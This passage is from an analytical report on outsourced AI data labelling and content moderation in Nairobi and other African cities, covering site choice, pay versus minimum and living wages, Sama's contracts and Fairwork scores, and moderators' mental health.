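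Researchers could test much of this by reading clients' contracts. Thirty days' notice and no guaranteed volume of work would confirm that a client could leave cheaply, while a two-year commitment would suggest that it couldn't. Price schedules would show whether clients demanded regular price cuts and whether an outsourcing firm could pass the cost of a pay rise on to them. A clause making the outsourcing firm cover any claims by workers would show that the client had thought about legal risk. Such clauses may be routine, though, so researchers would need to compare the Kenyan contract with the same client's contracts in other countries.

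Contracts rarely explain why a client chose a city, so documents comparing possible sites would matter even more than the contracts. If Facebook's documents from before 2019 listed weak unions or a low risk of lawsuits as advantages of Nairobi, that would be direct evidence for the critics' argument. Some of these documents may still come out in court, because the moderators' case against Meta depends partly on how much control the company had over their work.

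## How Nairobi compares with other African cities

Companies' files may never become public, but comparing Nairobi with other African cities provides a rougher test of the four explanations. If cheap graduates, undersea cables, early firms or weak bargaining power were enough on their own to attract data work, other cities with the same feature should have attracted it too. Researchers and journalists have studied Gulu, Antananarivo, Cairo, Kigali and Accra closely enough to allow a comparison.

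### Gulu and Kampala

Sama has centres in both Nairobi and Gulu, so the two cities can be compared within one company. Sama finds the clients for both centres, which mainly label images and video. Muldoon and colleagues visited them in April and May 2023 and interviewed 46 workers and managers, including 19 Kenyans and 17 Ugandans. Sama arranged most of the interviews, but the researchers also found current and former staff independently and checked payslips.

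Labellers in Gulu, Uganda, were no cheaper than those in Kenya. The researchers heard of basic monthly pay of $146, $173 and $205 in Kenya, and $167, $199, $202 and $215 in Uganda. Sama's estimate of a living wage was also higher in Gulu ($220) than in Kenya ($201). Seven figures are too few to establish an average, and the $146 was one worker's account of what newcomers earned. Still, they suggest that Sama would have saved little on wages by moving work to Gulu.

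Gulu also had educated workers. Almost everyone the researchers interviewed there had a bachelor's degree, and one supervisor said the company now hired only graduates for entry-level jobs. But the town has only about 200,000 people, so a firm that needed 2,000 labellers would have to hire one in every 100 residents, compared with fewer than one in 2,000 in Nairobi. For a company that may win a large contract at short notice, the number of available graduates could matter more than small differences in pay.

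Kampala, Uganda's capital, would be a fairer comparison with Nairobi, but there is very little evidence about it. Only two of the 66 people who gave Pidoux and colleagues a location were in Uganda. Sama put the living wage in Kampala at $236, higher than in Gulu or Kenya.

### Antananarivo's French clients

Data companies in Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, work mainly for French clients. Between 2020 and 2022, Paola Tubaro's team collected 294 questionnaires from data workers in Madagascar, interviewed 215 people (180 of them workers) and observed four data companies in the capital for *Where does AI come from?* The study reached far more workers than any of the Nairobi studies described so far.

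The workers enter data for shopping websites, transcribe newspaper articles and update maps for military use. Some, on the outskirts of Antananarivo, also watched security cameras in French shops to spot shoplifting that the cameras were supposed to detect automatically.

Most data work in Madagascar takes place in the offices of small and medium-sized companies. Home internet is expensive there, which makes platform work less common. Suppose a good connection costs $300 a month. A person working alone at home could hardly afford it, but in an office with 30 workers it comes to $10 each. Expensive internet can therefore push data work into offices without driving it out of a country.

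Madagascar is a former French colony, and 26% of its people speak French, often as a second language. Its free-zone rules also favour foreign investors. Malagasy companies were already running call centres and similar services for overseas clients in the 1990s, and the industry later added data work. An early start seems to have helped Antananarivo, as it helped Nairobi, but language and colonial ties determined which clients its firms could easily reach.

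The effect of language alone is harder to judge. Tubaro's team went to Madagascar after finding that French technology companies were looking for workers in French-speaking countries. Because the study started from places that already had the work, it can't show how often companies pass over countries that share their language. A history of French rule also doesn't distinguish Madagascar from Senegal and Ivory Coast, which were French colonies too.

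Antananarivo also suggests that clients can't always move data work at almost no cost. A company selling "automatic" cameras needs workers who will keep quiet about how the cameras work, and updating military maps involves sensitive data. Some projects last up to a few years, and large deals give local firms a little bargaining power. Even so, workers often have short contracts and are often paid late.

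### Offices and platforms in Cairo

Tubaro's team also interviewed managers at three data companies in Cairo. This study was much smaller because Covid restrictions had disrupted the team's plans. The companies worked for clients in China and the Gulf. One owner said employees in a suburban office checked feeds from Chinese face-recognition cameras.

Language may decide where a client sends text or hateful posts, but it matters much less for images. Comparing faces, for example, presumably requires little Chinese. This weakens the idea that Nairobi got its image-labelling work because its workers speak English.

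Other Egyptians work through platforms. For *Data Work in Egypt* (2025), Raymond, Neveux and colleagues surveyed people on Microworkers and Clickworker between May and September 2024. They posted the questionnaire as a task on each platform, received 639 complete responses and later held ten small focus groups. Respondents labelled images and text, transcribed recordings and tested apps, among other jobs. They were least active on Sundays, which the researchers took as a sign that most clients were in Europe, the United States and parts of Asia.

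The respondents earned an average of $59 a month for about 12 hours' work a week, or $1.22 an hour. A 160-hour month at that rate would pay $195, roughly the average Egyptian salary, but respondents complained that the supply of tasks was unreliable. The pay figures are rough, since the report also gives averages over three months of $49 for women and $54 for men, which don't fit a monthly average of $59.

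Egypt has educated people willing to do this work, since 70% of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree. One focus-group member believed that a task paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 abroad. Yet low pay doesn't always attract clients. In Venezuela, Tubaro's team found a platform that had limited local workers to 10% of the tasks in its international projects, partly because of complaints about quality. The researchers blamed power cuts, slow internet and old computers. By the earlier formula, Venezuelans' low pay gave them no advantage if clients accepted too few of their labels.

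Platform workers don't need a local employer, but most of the Egyptian respondents still lived in Cairo and Alexandria. Kenya's online freelancers are similarly concentrated in Nairobi. Big cities have more young graduates and better internet, so they will have many data workers even if no outsourcing firm opens an office there. These advantages probably explain some of the concentration of data workers in Nairobi.

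### Kigali, and the missing evidence on Lagos

Kigali is the clearest example of a city that had the infrastructure but little outsourcing work. Rwanda's government had laid fibre to every town and bought international bandwidth in bulk, and wholesale prices had fallen by 75%. One consultancy expected Rwandan outsourcing to grow from $29 million in 2009 to $274 million in 2020. But Mann and colleagues, who carried out 53 interviews in Rwanda, found so little outsourcing that they had to widen their study to include software companies, engineers and advertising agencies.

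Rwandans believed more firmly than Kenyans that the internet could overcome distance. The researchers suggest that managers who struggle to get online may not notice other obstacles until they have a good connection. Kenyan managers had already been disappointed to find that those obstacles remained once they had one.

Rwanda lacked Kenya's decade of experience in outsourcing. This favours the early-firms explanation, but Rwanda is also much smaller, and the study dates from 2014, before most of today's AI labelling existed.

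Lagos would be a better test than Kigali. It is far larger than Nairobi and has undersea cables and plenty of English-speaking graduates. Yet Majorel advertised for speakers of Yoruba and Hausa, two major Nigerian languages, to work in Nairobi. Pidoux and colleagues' map includes Teleperformance Nigeria but gives no usable figure for the number of data workers in Lagos. Without one, it is impossible to say whether clients passed over the city or its data workers have attracted less attention.

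The map lists Standard Bank, Vodacom and the supermarket chain Spar among the clients of Realm Digital, a South African firm. Some South African firms may therefore depend less on American technology companies than Nairobi's do, but one firm's client list is weak evidence.

### Meta's moderators in Accra

Meta kept the location of its new African moderation office secret until April 2025, when *Suicide attempts, sackings and a vow of silence* (Wilmot and Hall, 2025) traced it to Accra. About 150 people there review posts from Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. They work for Majorel, a Teleperformance company, according to eNCA's *Lawyers probe 'dire' conditions for Meta content moderators in Ghana*.

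Many of the moderators in Accra came from other countries, including some in East Africa. Employers in Nairobi had earlier recruited West Africans to moderate posts.

The moderators' basic wage was £65 a month, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025), less than half of the $190 that Invest Kenya gives for a Ghanaian call-centre agent. However, bonuses for meeting targets make up much of the moderators' pay, according to Foxglove's *Meta has transplanted Facebook content moderation to Ghana* (2025). Teleperformance says its basic pay is more than double Ghana's minimum wage, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media moderators' lives are getting worse* (2025). This is consistent with a basic wage of £65 if that minimum is very low.

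Moderators in Ghana seem to have much the same bargaining position as those in Nairobi. Foxglove says Majorel warns them that Meta could end the contract and put everyone out of work. Some told lawyers they had kept quiet because they feared having to return to conflict zones. Wilmot and Hall report that the company fired at least one worker who had pushed for better conditions. Foxglove supports moderators' lawsuits and was raising money for its Ghana investigation, so it has an interest in the story. Meta says it respects the right of outsourced employees to organise.

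### Did the work move from Nairobi?

Sama stopped moderating Facebook content in Nairobi in 2023, and Foxglove met Facebook moderators in Accra in early 2025. Foxglove describes this as a move from Nairobi to Accra, as do Wilmot and Hall. The Accra office recruited East Africans, which supports that account, because an office handling only West African posts would have had less reason to do so.

But none of these reports says when the Accra office opened or which languages it covers. The Accra office also has only 150 moderators, while 260 lost their jobs in Nairobi. Meta may have sent some of the work elsewhere or cut it. Much of the work probably moved to Accra, but the reports don't show that all of it did.

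The reasons for the move to Accra are less clear, and the published replies from Meta and Teleperformance don't explain the choice of city. Any explanation has to cover both why Sama's contract ended and why the work didn't continue in Nairobi with another supplier.

Accounts differ on who ended the contract. Sama announced in January 2023 that it was giving up the work, but Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, a former moderator, writes in her report for the Data Workers' Inquiry that Meta terminated the contract without warning. Daniel Motaung's lawsuit, filed in May 2022, came early enough to have played a part, but the lawsuit by more than 180 moderators can't have caused the contract to end, because it challenged the redundancies that followed.

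The later lawsuit could explain why Meta didn't stay in Nairobi. Foxglove says Meta was trying to transfer the work to Majorel's Kenyan operation when a court ordered that the Sama moderators' contracts remain in place. It says Meta then left the country instead of complying. If Foxglove is right about the original plan, lower wages in Accra were not enough to make Meta choose that city at first. Majorel was recruiting in Nairobi in 2022, which fits this account, although some of those jobs may have been for TikTok.

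The work may also have moved to Accra for other reasons. Majorel, Meta's supplier, had announced its Accra site in February 2022, before either lawsuit, so it already had somewhere to put the work. Ghana's currency fell sharply that year, which made Accra cheaper in dollars. Teleperformance bought Majorel in 2023 and may have reorganised its offices.

Some outsourced work stayed in Kenya despite legal trouble. Meta kept its labelling contract with Sama, and Teleperformance still has a Kenyan subsidiary. In September 2026, Radio France Internationale reported that a French union and two Kenyan civil-society groups had served Teleperformance with formal notice over employees' rights in Kenya.

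A similar dispute in Spain shows why timing alone can't establish that lawsuits make Meta leave. Telus International laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 after its moderation contract with Meta ended, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). More than half of them had already started legal action over alleged pay discrimination, and a minority union claims the layoffs were retaliation. Telus blamed the end of the contract, and the main unions agreed to the redundancy package. To judge whether lawsuits influence Meta's decisions to leave, one would need to know how often it ends contracts in places where nobody has sued.

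The Kenyan court order is the most likely reason that Meta didn't continue in Nairobi, mainly because Foxglove's account explains why Meta left the city after planning to transfer the work within it. But much of the evidence comes from Foxglove, which was involved in the lawsuit. If Meta chose Accra to avoid the courts, it faced possible legal action there too before long. By April 2025 Foxglove and a Ghanaian consultancy, Agency Seven Seven, were investigating conditions in Accra with a view to suing.

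### The cities side by side

In the table, pay for call-centre agents comes from Invest Kenya's national figures for 2024. The other pay figures come from the studies above and cover different years and jobs, so they can't be ranked against each other. A dash means comparable evidence is missing.

| City | Monthly pay | Main languages or clients | Connectivity | Anchor firms | Legal risk for clients and firms |
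|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi | $336 (call centre); $146–205 (Sama, basic) | English and many African languages; American clients | Fibre since 2009 | Sama, CloudFactory, Teleperformance | Courts have let moderators sue Meta |
| Gulu | $167–215 (Sama, basic) | Sama's international clients | Good enough for a labelling centre | Sama | – |
| Kampala | – | – | – | – | – |
| Accra | $190 (call centre); £65 (moderators, before bonuses) | Meta; full list of languages unknown | Good enough for video moderation | Majorel (Teleperformance) | Lawyers preparing a possible case in 2025 |
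| Antananarivo | Similar to other local outsourcing jobs | French; mainly French clients | Home internet expensive | Small and medium-sized firms | – |
| Cairo | $264 (call centre); $59 (platforms, part-time, all Egypt) | Chinese and Gulf clients for small firms | – | Small firms | 2025 labour law leaves platform workers outside its protections |
| Kigali | $196 (call centre) | – | National fibre network | None found by 2014 | – |
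| Lagos | – | English, Yoruba, Hausa | Undersea cables | Teleperformance | – |

### Which explanations does the comparison favour?

The comparison best supports the claim that early firms brought in the work. Sama took labelling to Gulu, and Majorel had chosen Accra before reporters found Meta's moderators there. Antananarivo and Cairo already had outsourcing industries with foreign clients when they added data work. Kigali had no active outsourcing industry, and researchers found hardly any data work there. In each of these cities, existing access to clients seems to have mattered more than a small difference in wages.

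The comparison gives less support to clustering as an explanation. Nairobi had hundreds of experienced moderators, but Meta still moved its moderation work to Accra, where Majorel brought in people from abroad. Moderation for one company is a small part of Nairobi's data work, though, so this doesn't show that the rest would be equally easy to move.

Wages seem an even weaker reason for choosing one African city over another, since Sama's labellers cost about the same in Gulu as in Nairobi. The comparison with Gulu does support the argument about skills, because a large city like Nairobi can supply many more graduates at short notice. Kigali's example suggests that cables and government support are not enough to make a city a hub. Data work also survives in offices in Antananarivo, where ordinary households struggle to afford a good connection.

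Weak bargaining power doesn't distinguish Nairobi from other African cities. Egypt's platform workers lack many of the protections that employees have, and Accra's moderators fear losing their jobs and having to leave the country. The events of 2023 make it more plausible that clients leave when workers gain some power, but they explain little about why those clients came to Nairobi.

Nairobi's closest rivals for American clients are other cities with many English speakers, such as Accra, Kampala and Lagos. There is less evidence on two of those three than on the other cities.

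Eight cities are also too few to separate the four explanations properly. If each is either present or absent in a city, there are 16 possible combinations, and eight cities can cover at most half of them. The advantages also often occur together, because a capital tends to have the graduates, the best cables and the oldest firms. The studies span more than a decade, and none counts all the data workers in a city.

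The choice of cities probably also makes the early-firms explanation look stronger than it is. Researchers mostly study cities that already have data work, so they find the firms that brought it in. A city whose call centres had foreign clients but lost their bids for labelling contracts would be more useful to study. If there are many such cities, having early firms with foreign clients is not enough to make a city a hub either.

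## Are the jobs well paid and secure?

People disagree about whether the jobs are good. Defenders compare them with the other work a young Kenyan could get, while critics compare the pay with the cost of living or with what the client pays the outsourcing firm.

Since August 2025, Sama has paid its workers in Kenya at least 30,805 shillings (about $238) a month. That is 48% more than the legal minimum wage plus housing allowance for a general labourer in Nairobi, but 11% less than an independent estimate of a living wage in rural Kenya, where rents are lower than in Nairobi.

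### Minimum wages and living wages

Kenya's minimum wage varies by occupation and area. WageIndicator's *Minimum Wage* (2026) lists separate rates for cleaners, receptionists, cashiers and many others, but data labellers have no rate of their own. Checking whether they earn the minimum therefore requires deciding which listed job is most like theirs.

The lowest urban minimum wages rose by 12% in 2026. Employers in Nairobi must now pay a general labourer at least 18,047 shillings a month and a night watchman 20,134, according to The Star (2026). These amounts exclude housing allowance, which Khusoko (2026) puts at 15% for domestic workers who don't live with their employer. Adding 15% brings the two rates to about 20,755 and 23,154 shillings.

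Many Kenyans earn less than the legal minimum wage. President Ruto complained in August 2026 about security companies that ignored the minimum, and allAfrica mentions reports of guards earning 6,000 to 8,000 shillings a month. Most workers are outside formal employment. Kenya had 18.1 million informal workers in 2025 and 3.3 million wage jobs in the modern sector, according to official figures that allAfrica reports. A job that pays the legal minimum is an improvement for someone who would otherwise be selling clothes by the roadside.

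A living wage is meant to cover a basic but decent life for a worker's family. The usual way to estimate one, the Anker method, divides the cost of food, housing and other needs for a typical family in a particular place by the number of earners. The Global Living Wage Coalition's *Living Wage for Rural Kericho, Kenya* (2025) estimates that a family of five needs 51,646 shillings a month and has 1.74 full-time workers, so each has to bring home about 29,700. The published living wage is higher, at 34,604 shillings, presumably to cover tax and other deductions.

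How much a labeller needs depends heavily on their family. A single labeller sharing a room in Nairobi could live on much less than 34,604 shillings, while a sole earner with a spouse and three children would need much more.

### What OpenAI paid and what the workers got

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, made the comparison between workers' pay and clients' payments well known. In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen workers labelled passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a tool that detects such text, and the tool later became part of ChatGPT.

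OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. The most junior labellers had a basic salary of 21,000 shillings a month, then about $170, plus a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material and commission for speed and accuracy. They took home at least $1.32 an hour after tax, or up to $1.44 if they exceeded all their targets. Quality analysts could take home up to $2. Take-home pay was therefore between 11% and 16% of OpenAI's hourly rate.

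Perrigo also pointed out that the minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist was $1.52 an hour at the time. But that wage is before tax and the workers' figures are after tax, so the comparison makes their pay look worse than it was.

Sama disputed the figures, saying workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, though it wouldn't say which jobs paid the most. It also said the $12.50 had to cover infrastructure and the salaries and benefits of labellers, quality analysts and team leaders.

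Invest Kenya put the 2024 price of a Kenyan call-centre seat at $870–1,160 a month, or about $5.40–7.25 an hour for a 160-hour month. The OpenAI project had extra costs, including counselling and the explicit-content bonus, but the bonus came to only about 44 cents an hour. On these rough figures, ordinary costs would account for about half of the $12.50, leaving Sama plenty for its American staff, setting up a small project, and profit.

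However, OpenAI may not have paid $12.50 for every hour worked. It told TIME that the contracts were worth about $150,000 by the time they ended, which would cover 12,000 hours at the agreed rate. If three dozen people had worked full-time from November 2021 to March 2022, they would have worked about 26,000 hours, and Sama would have received only about $6 an hour, close to the normal price of a seat. Perhaps OpenAI paid by the labeller's hour and Sama covered the analysts and team leaders out of that, as its reply implies. Or perhaps many of the workers joined late or divided their time between projects. Nobody can work out how much Sama made without the timesheets.

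A breakdown of the $12.50 would not settle whether the workers' pay was fair, because OpenAI could have paid more even if Sama's costs used up most of the money. Sama says it pays a fair wage for the region, according to WeeTracker's *OpenAI Paid Sama $12 An Hour Per Worker*. Naftali Wambalo, the mathematics graduate who became a labeller, rejects that standard. He told CBS's *60 Minutes* that companies shouldn't pay less for a job just because it is done in a poor country.

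The project was neither well paid nor secure. In February 2022 Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months earlier than planned, after OpenAI's instructions for a separate image project included illegal categories. But some employees said their managers attributed the cancellation to TIME's recent exposé of Sama's work for Facebook. Some labellers lost their jobs. Most moved to other projects and lost the $70 bonus, which had made up 29% of their pay before commission.

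### A randomised trial of Sama's jobs

*Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) provides the best evidence that these jobs can improve people's lives. The three MIT researchers worked with Sama to divide 1,115 applicants to its training programme into three groups by lottery. The applicants were aged 18 to 35, had finished secondary school and mostly came from low-income neighbourhoods. Sixty per cent were unemployed.

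One group got nothing. Another got a ten-day course in digital skills but could not go on to work at Sama. The third got the course and a referral for a job there, though they still had to pass the company's interviews. This group was about twice as large because Sama won a big contract during the study and needed to hire quickly.

Interviewers phoned the participants about 16 months after they joined the study, and again after two and a half years. The table shows the results of the later survey. For the two groups that received training, each figure is the control group's average plus the estimated effect.

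| | Control | Training only | Training and job referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 281 | 286 | 548 |
| Monthly earnings (shillings) | 13,440 | 15,474 | 18,413 |
| Unemployed | 30% | 29% | 20% |
| Hours worked per week | 27.3 | 28.0 | 33.4 |

People with a referral earned 37% more than the control group and were 10 percentage points less likely to be unemployed. They had also saved about 7,700 shillings more and relied less on money from relatives and the government. The increase in earnings was larger for women (60%) than for men (26%).

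These averages understate what a job at Sama was worth, because only about half of the people with a referral were ever hired. If the referral made no difference to the rest, those Sama hired gained roughly 10,000 shillings a month on average.

But much of the improvement came from having more work. The referral group worked 22% more hours than the control group, so its earnings per hour were only about 12% higher. Extra hours benefit people who can't find enough work, but they don't show that Sama paid much more per hour than other employers.

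The course alone did little. After 16 months, people who had received only the training seemed to be doing slightly worse than the control group. Atkin and colleagues think the course had encouraged them to hold out for technology jobs they couldn't get. The men later caught up with the control group and may have overtaken it, mostly by taking other kinds of work, but the women didn't catch up.

The trial's later results are fairly solid. About 85% of the control group and a similar share of the referral group answered the second survey. The first survey missed many more of the people with referrals, partly because they were at work when the interviewers called. About a fifth of the later interviews took place after Covid restrictions began, when Sama's staff could work from home and many others lost income. Excluding those interviews changed the earnings results little.

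The trial's age is a bigger limitation. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya* dates it to 2016–2020, and Sama was still a non-profit for most of that time. Sama's pay averaged $301 a month including benefits, which Atkin and colleagues describe as about 2.5 times the minimum wage. The trial can't show whether Sama's jobs are still that much better than the alternatives, or whether jobs at CloudFactory or on a labour platform ever were.

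The study also did not measure the effects of content moderation. The jobs it describes are mainly tagging images and preparing datasets, and it has no separate results for moderators. The referral group was on average more satisfied with life, by about half a step on a ten-step scale, but this is not evidence about people who spend their shifts watching violent videos.

### Three delivery centres in 2023

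Muldoon and colleagues cite the trial and accept that Sama's jobs raised incomes. But they also describe low pay that was hard to live on and a lack of job security, based on interviews in spring 2023 at two Sama centres in Nairobi and one in Gulu.

Sama advertised that it paid a living wage, but six of the seven basic salaries in the earlier comparison of Kenya and Uganda were below the living wage Sama's own staff had calculated. One Kenyan payslip, for example, showed 23,805 shillings a month, 13% less than Sama's figure of 27,469.

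A senior manager said everyone earned the living wage once benefits and average bonuses were included. That may be true, but a worker who misses her targets can't count on an average bonus to help pay that month's rent. Another employee admitted that the company liked to use the flexibility in the living wage estimate to "pay a little bit below".

Management told the researchers that most employees might have yearly contracts, but most of the workers the researchers met had contracts of one or three months, and some had contracts of only a week. One worker, interviewed on a Friday, had no contract for the following week and was afraid to think about what would happen, because so many people relied on their income.

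Staff worked from 8 am to 6 pm, with an hour of breaks that had to include trips to the toilet. Software recorded when they were working, idle or looking at another website. Those who missed their daily targets might have to stay an extra hour without pay, and those who kept missing them might have to work five or six unpaid hours on a Saturday. If the worker earning 23,805 shillings worked six unpaid hours every Saturday, her hourly pay would fall by about 11%, from 120 shillings to 107. Workers who still didn't improve could lose their jobs within six weeks.

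The short contracts also gave managers a lot of power over workers. Workers at more than one centre described managers pressuring women for sex, and several interviewees said male managers had offered women jobs or job security in return. One worker said managers avoided paying maternity leave by putting pregnant women "on the bench", without pay, shortly before they were due to give birth. She knew of five to seven cases. The interviews can't show how common these abuses were.

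Workers who had been at other outsourcing firms in the region generally thought Sama was one of the better ones, although the researchers didn't study those firms systematically.

### Fairwork's 2025 assessment

The 2023 interviews were part of Fairwork, a project based at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Berlin Social Science Centre that scores companies out of ten on how they treat workers. Sama initially scored zero. After it promised or made 24 changes, including the pay rise and 12-month contracts mentioned earlier, Fairwork gave it five. In its follow-up, Fairwork (2025) lowered the score to three.

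| Principle (maximum 2 points) | 2023 | 2025 | What was missing in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 2 | 1 | A living wage by independent estimates |
| Conditions | 2 | 1 | Paid leave and health insurance for casual workers |
| Contracts | 1 | 1 | Permanent contracts, and severance pay when contracts end |
| Management | 0 | 0 | Evidence that bullying and retaliation had stopped |
| Representation | 0 | 0 | An independent workers' body that Sama recognises |

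In 2023 Fairwork gave Sama points for some things it had only promised to do, but in 2025 it counted only existing policies and changes already made, so the lower score doesn't mean that conditions got worse. Fairwork couldn't confirm seven of the 24 changes Sama had promised. Twelve-month contracts, for example, still weren't the standard.

The two assessments also relied on different kinds of interviewees. Sama arranged most of the interviews in 2023, which may have favoured contented employees. In 2025 Sama didn't let Fairwork visit its centres in Kenya and Uganda or survey the whole workforce, so Fairwork found 32 workers through unions, other organisations and social media. People with complaints were probably more likely to respond.

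Some of the evidence doesn't depend on who volunteered. Sama confirmed its salary floor, and Fairwork found that the calculation behind it left dependants out of the food budget, contrary to the Anker method, which Sama says it follows. The omission matters because food is usually a poor family's largest expense. During the assessment, Sama raised the floor by 2.3%, from 30,120 to 30,805 shillings.

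Sama made or promised 22 changes this time. It now counts compulsory meetings, wellness sessions and delays outside a worker's control as paid time. It sets targets automatically from the team's average performance. New mothers don't have to work nights for at least five months after they return. Sama also agreed not to consider workers' past complaints when deciding whether to renew their contracts, but Fairwork couldn't yet judge whether that was working.

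Contracts on long projects now last at least as long as the project. This improves on one-month contracts, but workers still have no security beyond the client's current order, as the 2026 redundancies showed. One man had worked at Sama since 2021 on a series of fixed-term contracts, and as of October 2025 Sama had no permanent contracts for workers like him.

Many people stay at Sama for years despite the short contracts. The average stay for entry-level staff was 25 months in 2020, according to Atkin and colleagues, and managers told Muldoon's team in 2023 that employees often stayed for more than five years. This may mean that renewal is more dependable than the contracts suggest, or that workers have nowhere better to go. Workers who expect renewal but can't count on it will still find it hard to plan ahead or argue with a manager.

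Time on the bench can also erase much of the pay advantage. A labeller who earned Sama's minimum for nine months and spent the other three on the bench with no income would average 23,104 shillings a month over the year, almost exactly the legal minimum for a night watchman with housing allowance. Workers in 2023 described waiting for months, but Sama publishes no figures on how many people it benches or for how long.

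### Platform work and Chinese clients

Platform workers have even less protection. Ephantus Kanyugi, a finance graduate, joined CloudFactory in 2018 because he couldn't find a job in his field, and worked there on monthly contracts. He later moved to the platform Remotasks, where he earned well at first. He told The Gig Work Podcast that his pay then fell sharply while the tasks became more complicated.

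Some of the lowest recorded pay is for work for Chinese clients. A 2025 investigation by Rest of World, summarised in The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya*, found Chinese AI companies using WhatsApp to recruit Kenyans, many of them students, to label videos without contracts. The workers earned as little as 700 shillings, about $5.42, for shifts of up to 12 hours.

At 700 shillings for a full 12-hour shift, the pay is about 45 cents an hour, around a third of the lowest rate in the OpenAI project. Someone who worked 26 such shifts in a month would earn 18,200 shillings, roughly the current monthly minimum wage for a general labourer before housing allowance, but would have to work 312 hours to earn it. These are the lowest figures in the investigation, so they don't represent what Chinese clients typically pay.

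The Data Labelers Association and WageIndicator, a Dutch-based foundation that collects wage data, ran the most recent survey of workers in 2026, when Meta's withdrawal was causing redundancies at Sama. They received 57 complete responses. Men had earned an average of 26,107 shillings in the previous month from their main platform or outsourcing firm, and women 21,850, according to WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026). These averages are 15% and 29% below Sama's salary floor.

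After adjusting for hours, WageIndicator found that 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. The women did better on this measure despite earning less, most likely because some of the men worked long hours, up to 229 paid hours in the month, which lowered their hourly pay.

Only two in ten men and none of the women earned as much as WageIndicator's "Living Tariff", which is a living wage plus the costs that self-employed people pay themselves, such as insurance, internet and electricity. A freelancer who earns 25,000 shillings and spends 4,000 on internet and electricity is left with 21,000, whereas a worker in a delivery centre doesn't pay for either.

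Unpaid work makes the difference larger. Women in the survey averaged 20 hours of it a month. Pay per task can also be tiny. Kanyugi, now the association's vice-president, had recently seen a platform offering 30 cents for 1,000 tasks. At five seconds a task, that would be about 22 cents an hour.

The survey had only 57 volunteers, so it can't establish what Kenyan data workers earn on average. The association helped to distribute it, and people worried about their jobs may have been especially keen to respond. That probably affected the answers about insecurity more than those about pay. Nine in ten respondents were worried about their future. One hopeful sign is that CloudFactory now offers contracts of three or six months on new projects.

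### What would settle the argument?

The table puts the main figures side by side, in shillings a month.

| Pay or benchmark | Shillings a month |
|---|---|
| Security guards paid illegally low wages (2026) | 6,000–8,000 |
| Video labelling for Chinese clients, 26 shifts at the lowest reported rate (2025) | 18,200 |
| General labourer's minimum with housing allowance, Nairobi (2026) | 20,755 |
| Women in the 2026 survey, main employer only | 21,850 |
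| Night watchman's minimum with housing allowance, Nairobi (2026) | 23,154 |
| Men in the 2026 survey, main employer only | 26,107 |
| Sama's salary floor in Kenya (2025) | 30,805 |
| Living wage, rural Kericho (2025) | 34,604 |
| Average call-centre agent serving foreign clients (2024) | about 43,400 |

The last row complicates the defenders' case, because Sama's salary floor is well below Invest Kenya's average for call-centre agents, although Sama's managers say it pays more than the local rate for outsourcing. An average is normally higher than a minimum, and Invest Kenya's pay figures are not always consistent. Still, a graduate who could get either job might reasonably think Sama's pay was poor, even if a street trader might be very happy with it.

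Monthly salaries alone can't settle the dispute about pay, because how well the jobs pay depends heavily on unpaid hours and gaps between contracts. The most useful evidence would be a full year of payslips from a random sample of workers at several firms and platforms, along with records of their actual hours, time without assigned work and the costs they covered themselves. Comparing their earnings with a reliable living-wage estimate for Nairobi, broken down by family size, would show how many can support their dependants.

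To judge how wages compare with clients' payments, researchers would also need the invoices, including the number of hours billed, because an hourly rate is not enough. If Sama received $12.50 for every hour worked, it could easily have paid workers more, but if it received about $6, only OpenAI could easily have done so.

Finally, researchers could repeat the randomised trial with today's jobs and include moderators, platform workers and more than one company. Outsourcing firms often have far more qualified applicants than vacancies, so hiring some applicants by lottery would cost little. The new trial should measure health and income for several years, including after people leave, because a job that pays well for 18 months may be much less attractive if the worker then spends a year unemployed or too ill to work.

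## How moderation and labelling affect workers' mental health

Hardly anyone has assessed data workers' mental health before they start the job, so it is hard to tell whether the work makes them ill. A psychiatrist diagnosed more than 140 of Nairobi's former Facebook moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which can cause flashbacks, nightmares and anxiety long after a traumatic experience. Studies of moderators elsewhere have found much lower rates of PTSD, partly because researchers chose participants differently.

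### How the work can cause harm

People can learn fear by watching others get hurt, which usually helps them avoid danger. But Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, point out that the same process can lead to PTSD and depression. Under the standard American diagnostic manual, images on a screen can count as a cause of PTSD if viewing them is part of someone's job. Most people who experience trauma never develop PTSD, so exposure alone doesn't explain who becomes ill.

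James Oyange thought he was taking a customer-service job in a Nairobi call centre, but learned only after he started that he would be moderating violent and abusive posts. He told Cockerell (*In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work*, 2025) that he began looking at strangers in the street and wondering whether they could do what he had seen in the videos.

Speed targets add to the strain. Sama's Facebook moderators at first had 70 seconds for each item and later 50, according to court records examined in *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026). This raises the number of items a moderator would review in eight hours without a break from about 410 to 576. If one item in 20 is disturbing, a moderator would see about 29 disturbing items a day instead of 21, with less time to recover after each.

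Moderators have little control over which items they review. They can't skip an item for being too graphic, according to *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A moderator from Ethiopia's Tigray region told AlgorithmWatch that he had to review material from the war there. Some of it was so ambiguous that it hurt his performance scores and bonuses.

Confidentiality agreements make it difficult for moderators to talk about any of this. Odongo reports that many couldn't tell a therapist what was causing their symptoms. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed 166 moderators in other countries and found that those who had discussed their job with fewer people had worse symptoms of depression. Not talking about the job may have worsened their symptoms, but depressed people also tend to withdraw from others.

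### The diagnoses in the moderators' case

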